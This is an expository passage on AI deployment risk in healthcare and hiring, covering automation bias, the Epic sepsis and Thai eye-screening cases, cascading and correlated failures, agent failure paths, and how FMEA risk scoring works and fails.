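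In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right. The physician failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of these (36%). In another 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 (35%). The two rates are almost the same, but failing to adopt a correct answer led to more than three times as many wrong answers as giving one up, because CORA was right in most of these disagreements.

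### Too many alerts and too little practice

*Alert fatigue* means that people respond less to warnings after seeing many false ones. It builds up over weeks of work, so a trial in which a doctor judges six cases in 75 minutes can't measure it.

Each month the clinic's emergency filter flags 585 messages, of which 90 are real emergencies, and misses 10 other emergencies. Suppose the nurse has learned that most flags are false and now dismisses one in ten of the flagged real emergencies after a glance. The clinic then misses another 9, for a total of 19 a month, but a test of the filter alone would find only 10.

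A less sensitive filter could then be safer. Suppose it flags only 85 of the 100 emergencies but halves the false alarms to about 248. The nurse now sees about 333 flags a month, and about one in four is real. If this keeps her attentive enough to dismiss only 2% of the real ones, 83 patients get help instead of 81. The clinic would have to measure how she responds to fewer alarms to know whether the change helps in practice.

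*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability that people no longer practise. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 participants, some of whom had AI help with tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. They did better while they had the help, but once it was removed, they did significantly worse than people who had never had it, and they were more likely to give up. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants in that study chose when to ask for help, so those who asked most may have been weaker to begin with, an explanation that Liu's random assignment rules out.

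Both studies cover short tasks, and neither shows that radiologists become worse at reading mammograms after five years of working with AI. Such a loss of skill would matter for safety because deployers often rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes, and that person needs the skill to notice them.

### How model errors and human errors combine

Suppose the clinic's chatbot now drafts answers to patients' questions, and a nurse approves or rewrites each one. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong drafts that the nurse catches and corrects, and *r* the share of right drafts that she wrongly rejects and replaces with a wrong answer. A patient can get a wrong answer in two ways: the draft was wrong and the nurse missed it, or the draft was right and she spoiled it. Adding these gives:

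team error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

If *e* = 5%, *c* = 40% and *r* = 10%, then 50 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong. The nurse catches 20 of these, and the other 30 reach patients. She also makes 95 of the 950 right drafts wrong. Patients therefore get 125 wrong answers (12.5%), compared with 50 (5%) from the chatbot alone.

Now suppose the developer halves the model's error rate to 2.5%. Of 1,000 drafts, 25 are wrong and 15 of those get through, while the nurse spoils 97.5 of the 975 correct ones. The total error rate falls only to 11.25%. Halving *r* instead, with the original model, would reduce it to 7.75%.

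The nurse catches 20 of the original model's wrong drafts, so she reduces the number of wrong answers only if she rejects fewer than 20 right drafts, which is less than 2.1% of them. This limit falls as the model improves, to about 1% at an error rate of 2.5%.

Chanda and colleagues report counts from which the same quantities can be calculated for real physicians. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, so *e* is 12.5%. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *c* is 34%. They reached the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so *r* is 10%. The team error was 17.4%, much lower than the physicians' 29.2% without help but higher than CORA's 12.5% alone.

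The formula counts all errors equally, but a clinic should give more weight to those that could do more harm. If the 20 drafts that the nurse catches could each have killed someone and the 95 she spoils are about parking, her review is worthwhile, and the law may require a human check anyway. The formula also treats *c* and *r* as fixed when *e* changes, but a nurse who hardly ever sees a mistake may stop looking for one. If *c* fell from 40% to 20% when the model improved, the total would be 11.75% instead of 11.25%, and 40% of the benefit of the better model would be lost.

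### Do the usual remedies work?

**Warnings.** Most chatbots display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed warnings would help. They randomly assigned 500 people to five groups. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four also read a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each group's cards were either general or specific to health, and either did or did not explain how the errors arise. Everyone then viewed the same five scripted conversations about health.

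The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the cards about health reduced it further. But overall, the cards did not make participants more confident about when to rely on AI. Participants who knew more about AI did gain confidence, compared with similar people who saw only the disclaimer. Those who knew less lost more trust and gained no confidence. The measure of knowledge was crude, with only two questions.

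Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, and participants did not have to accept or reject answers that might be wrong. Lower trust could make people catch more bad advice, reject more good advice, or both. Suppose the clinic's model is right 95% of the time, and a warning makes the nurse catch 60% of wrong drafts instead of 40%, but also reject 12% of right ones instead of 10%. The team's error rate then rises from 12.5% to 13.4%. When a model is right this often, a general increase in suspicion can easily do more harm than good.

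**Explanations.** In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some had no help. The others saw GPT-4 output in the form of a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possibilities, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without help and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

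Spitzer and colleagues' figures give only weak support to their conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time without. GPT-4 was also right more often when it had to write out its reasoning, in 80% of cases against 75%. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The list of five possibilities was worse than either alternative, because radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time.

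Citations can also mislead people. When CORA was right, Chanda and colleagues' physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases where they thought a source supported it and 34% where they didn't. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small. The physicians also judged the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already believed the answer. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI recommendations.

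**Training.** All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically, but they still did worse when the advice contained errors. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

A signal that changes from case to case looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Unlike a general warning, a traffic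 light can make people more suspicious of bad advice without making them doubt all advice. But it works only if the other models detect the error, and they may detect a planted error more easily than one that all the models tend to make.

**Structured questioning.** In Breda and colleagues' trial, chatbots that interviewed the user first gave more accurate diagnoses. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) checked whether newer models do this without being told to. They sent scripted messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. Each of the four scripts began with a vague complaint, such as vomiting that the patient blamed on food poisoning, and revealed the danger later. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave home care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The other three conversations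 used a script that opened with chest pain, and all three models began with emergency warnings and questions.

The researchers then added a short instruction to ask about urgent signs first, correct unsafe plans, direct the patient to the right level of care, and write a summary for a clinician. Conversations that opened with home-care advice fell from 9 to 0, and those with a structured summary rose from 0 to 10.

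A deployer can easily make this change without retraining the model, but it did not ensure that the models asked the right questions. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. The diabetes came up later in the script regardless of what the model asked, but a real patient who blames last night's dinner might never mention it.

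## What goes wrong when the setting changes or systems are connected?

An AI system can fail because of its surroundings, even when users are careful and the instructions are good. One hospital may have older cameras, a slower laboratory, busier nurses and sicker patients than another. A supplier's software update may also change what the model receives. A test at one site covers only that site's conditions, and two well-known medical cases show how much those conditions matter.

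### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which prompt treatment can often prevent. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports that Thailand had only 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them working in Bangkok, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. The study tested a model on 25,326 photographs from the country's national screening programme. Every photograph was "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge, so the test couldn't show what would happen when a clinic took a blurred one.

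Google researchers then observed and interviewed nurses who used such a system at 11 clinics, for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). They visited clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Under the old procedure, a nurse assessed each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues found that some nurses were much better at assessing the photographs than others.

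The new system had trouble with photographs taken in poor light, and in the first six months it rejected about a fifth of all images. Rejecting an unclear photograph is cautious, but it could send the patient to a specialist who might find nothing wrong. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* lists the time, cost and travel among the concerns, along with slow internet connections that delayed screening or forced clinics to reschedule. The researchers used observation and interviews, which can explain these failures but can't show how many patients missed treatment because of them.

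Equipment in poorer places often produces less clear images. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* notes that field workers there may use handheld cameras without dilating the patient's pupils, which reportedly lowers the share of gradable images by about 20%. A model that accepts only clear images would therefore turn away more patients in the places with the fewest specialists.

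Later evidence is more encouraging. In a prospective Thai trial, the system correctly cleared around 95% of patients who did not need a referral, about the same as retina specialists. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a published comment on the trial, accepts that the system is robust but says important questions about its effect on care remain open, including whether patients who get an immediate result are more likely to see a specialist. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend their follow-up appointments. Fast results may therefore help patients a lot, provided that the clinic can take a usable photograph.

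### A sepsis alarm in US hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

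In 2021, University of Michigan researchers, including Andrew Wong, published an outside validation of the model based on 38,455 stays in their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Of these stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was only 0.63. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It picked out just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the patients an alarm could help most.

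Part of the gap came from Epic's decision to define sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so some alarms may have sounded only after a doctor suspected an infection. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues' (2024) *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

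The Epic sepsis model's performance also depended on the hospital. Outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

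In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It performed better than the first version at all four, but its performance still varied between them.

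| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row shows the effect of laboratory speed. In a patient's first hour, the model is unreliable without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before their blood count came back. The AUCs therefore overstate how useful the system is to a hospital with a slow laboratory.

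The model's AUC was highest at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital that treats many poor and uninsured people. Sepsis that begins outside hospital seems easier to predict, and specialist centres see more of the complicated cases. A model can thus perform better for an underserved population when it moves to a new setting. False alarms remain a problem everywhere, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. The alarms may also have inflated the model's apparent accuracy by prompting doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that counted towards the definition of sepsis.

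In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, so their patients would not benefit from a better model until the organisations installed it.

### New places and new workloads

The engineer Missy Cummings gave a similar example at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). She said the self-driving car company Cruise had expanded in San Francisco without training its cars enough on articulated buses. She argued that nobody should assume a system built for one context will work in another, and that people often overlook the risks of maintaining AI.

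An AI system can also change the work of the people around it. Another speaker at the workshop described a call centre that automated its easy calls. The workers lost the short breaks those calls had provided, and their stress and anxiety rose. Something similar could happen at the clinic in Ohio once the chatbot answers questions about dates and parking, and the receptionist hears mainly from patients who are upset, confused or seriously ill. If her manager then cut her hours because there were fewer calls, she would have less time for the patients who need her most.

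### How errors build up between firms

A request may pass through components from several firms before the user sees an answer. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use *cascade* for the way effects build up as one component's output becomes another's input. A component may add information, change the model's instructions, block part of an answer or reformat it. Each of these changes can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effect of another.

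Their main example is an imaginary mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff:

1. An employee writes that they are feeling overwhelmed.
2. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work.
3. An outside AI service analyses the request and reports a mental health crisis.
4. The company's server receives a crisis plan and passes it to a language model.
5. The model writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee's passing stress becomes a high-priority case with a formal report.

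The language model responded sensibly to the crisis plan, so a test of that model alone would find nothing wrong. A test of the whole chatbot might reveal the false alarm without showing where it began. The outside service might have classified the employee's message as harmless if the database hadn't added the other messages.

No single party can see all of this. The supplier of the outside service may not know that a positive result triggers a formal report, and the employer can't see how the service reaches its result. Neumann and Singh point out that an open model, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, doesn't solve the problem, because the software around it may still be closed. Responsibility also becomes unclear, so an employee who wants the report withdrawn could spend weeks finding out which firm has to correct what.

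A cascade could undo the clinic's repair. Suppose the chatbot now writes "4 March", but another firm's text-message service shortens dates to save space. The patient again receives "03/04". The chatbot's log still contains "4 March", so the clinic would have to look at the message on the patient's phone to find the fault.

Neumann and Singh recommend tracing data through every component, which would also help investigators after an incident. They acknowledge that publishing the instructions behind a safety filter could help attackers get around it. They rely on examples and earlier research and do not measure how often cascades cause harm, so their statement that unintended failures become "inevitable" in such systems is stronger than their evidence supports.

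### When everyone makes the same mistake

Organisations that never exchange data can still fail together if they use similar models. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they all use one model that always gives her the same answer, the chance is one in ten. She receives one wrong rejection on average either way, and an auditor who checked each employer separately would find the same 10% error rate. But a single rejection harms her much less than rejection by all ten, which leaves her without a job.

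*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often commercial systems fail on the same cases. It covered nine systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three for each of three tasks, and used 11 datasets. The table shows results for one dataset per task. Multiplying the three systems' error rates gives the share of cases all three would get wrong if their errors were independent.

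| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong if independent | All wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising facial emotions (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Recognising spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Judging whether text is positive (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Systems can all fail on the same input because it is hard, such as a noisy recording, so shared failures don't prove a shared design flaw. Toups and colleagues found that the systems failed together more often on faces that people disagreed about, but sometimes did so on faces that nearly everyone labelled the same way. For difficulty alone to explain the results, about a quarter of all cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. The companies disclose too little about their models for outsiders to test other explanations, such as shared training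 data.

Updates did little for the people whom every system failed. On the WAIMAI dataset, Amazon's 2021 version got 303 more cases right than its 2020 version. It fixed 78 cases that all three systems had got wrong, but created 78 new ones. Across all the updates, cases where both other systems failed made up 27% of those available to fix but only 10% of the improvement. Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI for *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that software providers may not know their systems are all failing the same people.

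Human experts can also fail together. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' results coincided more than those of two AI models. But the models' shared failures varied by skin tone: they were 8.2 percentage points more common than independent errors would produce for the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less common for the lightest. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin tone. A second model's opinion was therefore least useful for patients with dark skin.

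### Shared rejection in hiring

The best evidence from real use comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It uses data on about 4.2 million job applications, made by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The data came from pymetrics, a company whose models scored applicants on how they played online games. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

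Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have got none. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and still found more shared rejection than chance would produce. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor result could count against someone at several companies. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms without a common screening company. Rejections there matched what would be expected if the firms had decided independently.

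The paper's headline figure is that 4% of people who applied for exactly ten positions were rejected for all ten, but that is only about 20 of 522 people. The paper's simulation, which ran 939 applicants through 495 models, is more informative about what applicants could do. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. But when applicants applied only for a realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

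Averages across employers also hid racial differences. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which satisfies the US guideline that each group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. But when positions were checked individually, 10.6% fell significantly short of that guideline for Black applicants. About a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

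The study has no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so some of the people rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable. The same problem affects a newer test of language models. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models to choose between two invented applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models picked the other one more than half the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6% before post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, and 17.3% after it.

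Bone and colleagues attribute most of that increase to better agreement about skills and experience. Even ten perfect models would exclude about half of all applicants in this design, because they would always agree on the better applicant. The difference by age is more worrying, because the researchers changed the graduation date without changing the applicant's qualifications. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. An older applicant who faces this bias at one company would probably face it at others too.

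*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that a single shared algorithm raises the risk that someone is excluded everywhere, and argues that a stronger objection to using only one algorithm is that it yields less information. The pymetrics data suggest that the company's models, at least, do raise that risk. They don't show that every shared model would have the same effect, or that employers using their own judgement would reject fewer qualified people.

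### Agents that choose their own steps

An AI agent is a system that plans a task, calls on other software and carries out actions with little human approval. In an ordinary product, the developer decides which components handle a request. An agent may find and choose its tools during the task, so the chain of components may not exist until someone makes a request. With three tools to choose from at each of ten steps, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences. Neumann and Singh add that several agents can influence one another's choices, so an auditor who checks a single sequence learns little about the others.

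*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to write such failures down. A failure path is an ordered list of steps, each pairing a layer of the system with a failure mode. The seven layers are physical state, sensors, data, computation, action, environment and timing. The five failure modes are corruption, delay, omission, replay (old information mistaken for new) and the abuse of links between parts.

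In their example of a warehouse robot, a corrupted sensor reading corrupts the robot's data. This delays its computation, the robot misses its deadline for stopping, and it makes an unsafe movement. They then calculate a risk score for the path:

risk = (*F* × *R* × *E* × *S* × *A*) / *K*

*F* is how often the threat arises, *R* how easily it can reach the system, *E* how easy the weakness is to exploit, *S* how severe the final outcome is, and *A* how much the damage spreads along the way. *K* measures how well the safeguards work. It is the probability of catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them, and only safeguards on the path can raise it.

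For the robot, the probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds was 50.6% with safeguards. *K* was 1.527, so without safeguards the probability would be about 77%. Karim and colleagues got these figures from a simulation with default values, not from robots in a warehouse. The final risk score, about 2.6 million, has no unit and is useful only for comparing one path or safeguard with another. The next section covers FMEA, another way to rank an agent's possible failures.

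Suppose the clinic in Ohio replaces its chatbot with an agent that can move appointments. The calendar software sends the agent an old list of free times (data, replay). The agent chooses a slot that another patient has already taken (computation, corruption). It cancels the original appointment before the calendar rejects the new one, and never restores the original (action, omission). The patient now has no blood test booked. A more capable language model might choose the same slot, because the list looked valid. The clinic can prevent the lost appointment by making the calendar software block any cancellation until it has confirmed the new booking.

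This works only for a path that somebody has thought of. The method analyses the paths that a given system design allows, so an agent that later finds a new tool can create a path that the analysis didn't cover. The clinic could limit the agent to previously checked tools, but the agent would then be unable to do some tasks.

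## How does failure mode and effects analysis work?

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team takes the parts or steps of a system one at a time, works out how each could fail and what would follow, and ranks the possible failures to decide what to fix first. Karim and colleagues' failure paths instead follow one chain of events through a system. The US military set out the FMEA procedure in 1949, NASA's contractors were using versions of it by the early 1960s, and carmakers took it up in the 1970s. Hospitals followed in the early 1990s, according to Shebl, Franklin and Barber's *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012).

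### From a function to a priority

A team from several professions starts by writing down what each part of the system is for. If the clinic in Ohio writes that the patient should know which day to come, and not just that the chatbot should state the booked date, the team has to ask how a patient could end up with the wrong day. One such failure mode is a date that can be read two ways.

The team then traces the failure forwards to its effects and backwards to its causes. Here, the effects are a missed blood test and possibly a bleed, and the cause is a format that uses only numbers. Next, the team lists the existing controls, meaning anything that already prevents the failure or would reveal it in time. The clinic has none for this failure.

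The team then gives each failure mode three scores, usually from 1 to 10:

- **Severity (S)** is how bad the effect would be.
- **Occurrence (O)** is how often the failure happens.
- **Detection (D)** is how hard it is to notice the failure before it does harm.

The *risk priority number* (RPN) is the product S × O × D, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. The clinic's team might produce the following table. On its severity scale, 5 is a delay in routine care, 7 a hospital stay, 8 a lasting injury and 10 a death. The team scores each failure by its usual serious outcome rather than the worst imaginable one.

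| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: the date has two readings | Numbers-only format | Missed blood test | None | 7 | 4 | 9 | 252 |
| Staff: the nurse dismisses a real emergency | Most flags are false | Emergency waits | A colleague rereads some dismissed flags | 7 | 5 | 6 | 210 |
| Data: the chatbot gives an old appointment | It reads last night's copy of the diary | Wasted trip, late check-up | Reminder text the day before | 5 | 6 | 5 | 150 |
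| Patient: leaves out the decisive symptom | Does not know that it matters | Emergency waits | Chatbot asks about urgent signs | 7 | 5 | 4 | 140 |
| Model: the filter does not flag an urgent message | Unfamiliar wording | Emergency waits | Nurse reads unflagged messages each evening | 7 | 3 | 4 | 84 |

These numbers can't be interpreted without knowing the scale used. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* reproduces a Canadian scale on which a failure that puts someone in hospital scores 3, whereas the clinic gives the same kind of failure a 7.

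The detection score is easy to read backwards. By convention, a high score means the failure is hard to detect, so all three scores rise with the risk. Some papers on AI word it the other way round. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes detection as the effectiveness of the mechanisms that catch a failure, which suggests that a high score is good. An example in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) rates the detection of a deceptive AI system as extremely low and treats this as a reason for more concern. If one member of the clinic's team read the scale in reverse and gave the date problem a 2 instead of a 9, its RPN would fall from 252 to 56, moving it from the top of the table to the bottom.

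The last steps are to make a change and score the failure again. The clinic changes the format to "4 March", which lowers the occurrence score from 4 to 1 and the RPN from 252 to 63. Severity stays at 7 because a patient who got the wrong day would suffer the same harm, and detection stays at 9 because nobody checks yet. The clinic could also lower the detection score by having the chatbot ask patients to repeat the day of the week.

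A weakness of rescoring is that the team marks its own work. Westgard QC's *Pop Quiz* describes a study of hospital teams, many of which judged their success by how far the RPN had fallen rather than by what they had changed or what happened afterwards. The clinic would do better to count missed blood tests before and after the change. It should also reopen the table whenever a component changes. For example, a new text-message service that shortened dates would bring back the old failure, but the table would still show 63.

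### Scoring groups separately

The filter is last in the table, with an RPN of 84, but that score applies to patients who write fluent English. Each month the filter misses only 2 of their 80 urgent messages, and a fluent patient who gets no reply usually phones. It also misses 8 of the 20 urgent messages from patients with limited English. These patients are less likely to phone, and the nurse who reads unflagged messages in the evening may not recognise an emergency in an oddly worded message. Help therefore reaches them later, and the usual outcome is a lasting injury.

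| Patients | S | O | D | RPN | Rank among the five failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 7 | 3 | 4 | 84 | Last |
| Limited English | 8 | 6 | 7 | 336 | First |
| Average, weighted by urgent messages | | | | 134 | Last |

The average is 0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 336, or about 134. A team that used it would fix the date format, the false alarms, the diary and the chatbot's questions before the most serious problem on the list. The smaller the group that scores 336, the closer the average gets to 84, and a team that pictured only a typical patient would write 84.

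A team can't score every group for every failure. Five failure modes and 32 combinations of traits would make 160 rows, most of them without data. The team has to choose the groups for which it has some reason to expect a different score. For example, if a filter's developers trained it mainly on fluent English, the team could score people who write less fluent English separately.

In *FMEA-AI*, Li and Chignell (2022) propose making this a standard part of the method. In their version, analysts name the user groups that each failure affects and consider fairness when rating both its likelihood and its severity. They define fairness as satisfying people's claims in proportion to the strength of those claims. At the clinic, two patients with the same emergency have equally strong claims to the nurse's attention, so a filter that misses far more of one group's emergencies treats that group unfairly,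 whatever its overall score. Li and Chignell contrast this with impact assessments that give a regulator one risk level for a whole AI system. An engineer can't work out from a single level which component to repair or for whom.

Teams also lose information when they average the raters' scores. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, an FMEA of a cancer treatment, the highest RPN from any one rater was 320, but the highest average for any failure was 207. The rater who gave the 320 may have misunderstood the step or seen it go wrong, and asking them is the quickest way to find out. A UK radiotherapy team did something like this in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*. For 17 of its 34 failure modes, the members' scores for severity, occurrence or detection varied by more than 5 points, so they met, discussed those modes and agreed on final scores.

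### Why multiplying the scores goes wrong

A failure that kills a patient once in a while might score 9, 2 and 5, and one that makes patients wait ten minutes for a reply every week might score 3, 6 and 5. Both have an RPN of 90, but few clinics would consider them equally important.

The scores are ranks, so their product, the RPN, has no fixed meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues' hospital teams used an occurrence scale on which 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days. On that scale, a failure that moves from 5 to 8 becomes six times as frequent and its RPN rises by 60%, while a failure that moves from 8 to 9 becomes eight or nine times as frequent but its RPN rises by only 12.5%.

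Shebl and colleagues also set out several objections by Bowles, an engineer. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be an RPN. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900, so a 100-point gap at the top of the scale may be a single step. Some values, such as 60 and 120, each come from 24 different combinations of scores.

The same change in a score can also have different effects. Severity, occurrence and detection scores of 3, 8 and 8 multiply to 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first result to 256 but the second only to 216. The result therefore rises more when a frequent nuisance gets slightly worse than when a rare but serious injury does.

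In 2019, the American and German car industry associations replaced the RPN with *Action Priority* in the industry's main handbook. Teams still score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but they look up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the scores. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and assigns a high, medium or low priority for action. If the priority is high, the team must either improve its controls or write down why the existing ones are good enough.

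Action Priority rates scores of 9, 2 and 5 as medium and scores of 3, 6 and 5 as low, so they no longer tie. The clinic's filter is a low priority for fluent patients and a high priority for patients with limited English. Action Priority is the better way to combine the scores, and a hospital or software company could adopt it at no cost. It doesn't make the scores more accurate, though, and a team that scored the risks only for its typical patient would still get a "low" rating.

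### Do different teams find the same failures?

In 2009, two teams at two large teaching hospitals in the same English health trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that need careful dosing. Each team listed about 50 failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists. One team's RPNs added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518, according to Westgard QC's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*.

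Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with the trust's incident reports. They found 22 relevant reports from three years, of which 13 described failures that the teams had foreseen. Of the other nine, seven were about doses that patients never received, the most commonly reported failure. Perhaps the teams overlooked it because they were working through the steps of giving a drug, which don't happen when a dose is missed. The clinic's table similarly has no row for the patient without a smartphone, who never reaches the chatbot.

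The teams' scores didn't match the reports either. The teams expected most of the failures at least once a month and usually gave them a severity of 5 to 7, whereas the staff who reported incidents mostly expected them about once a year and recorded no harm or minor harm. This comparison is weaker evidence against the method than the missing doses are, because staff don't report every incident, there were only 22 reports, and a team imagining a future failure will naturally think of a worse outcome than the one a nurse saw. But a hospital that used the scores to decide where to spend money would have relied on guesses that its own records didn't support.

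The results depend on who takes part. Shebl and colleagues' project invited 70 health professionals, and 14 took part. When the researchers later showed the results to the others, only three replied, and one of them pointed out that the teams had left out checks for allergies and the recording of a patient's weight and age. Different professions can also rate the same risks differently. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, physicists' and therapists' RPNs differed significantly for 12% of the failure modes. At the clinic, a developer, a nurse and a receptionist who all grew up in Ohio might never think of the date problem, but a patient from Portugal could have told them about it. A later section looks at how to involve the people affected.

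Estimating how often something will go wrong is harder with AI because, as Touzet and colleagues, who work mostly at the non-profit SaferAI, point out, new systems have little history to draw on. They suggest training experts to estimate probabilities and using varied panels, so that individual biases partly cancel out. That is sensible for a catastrophe that has never happened, but a clinic whose chatbot handles 10,000 messages a month can do better by counting how often each failure occurs.

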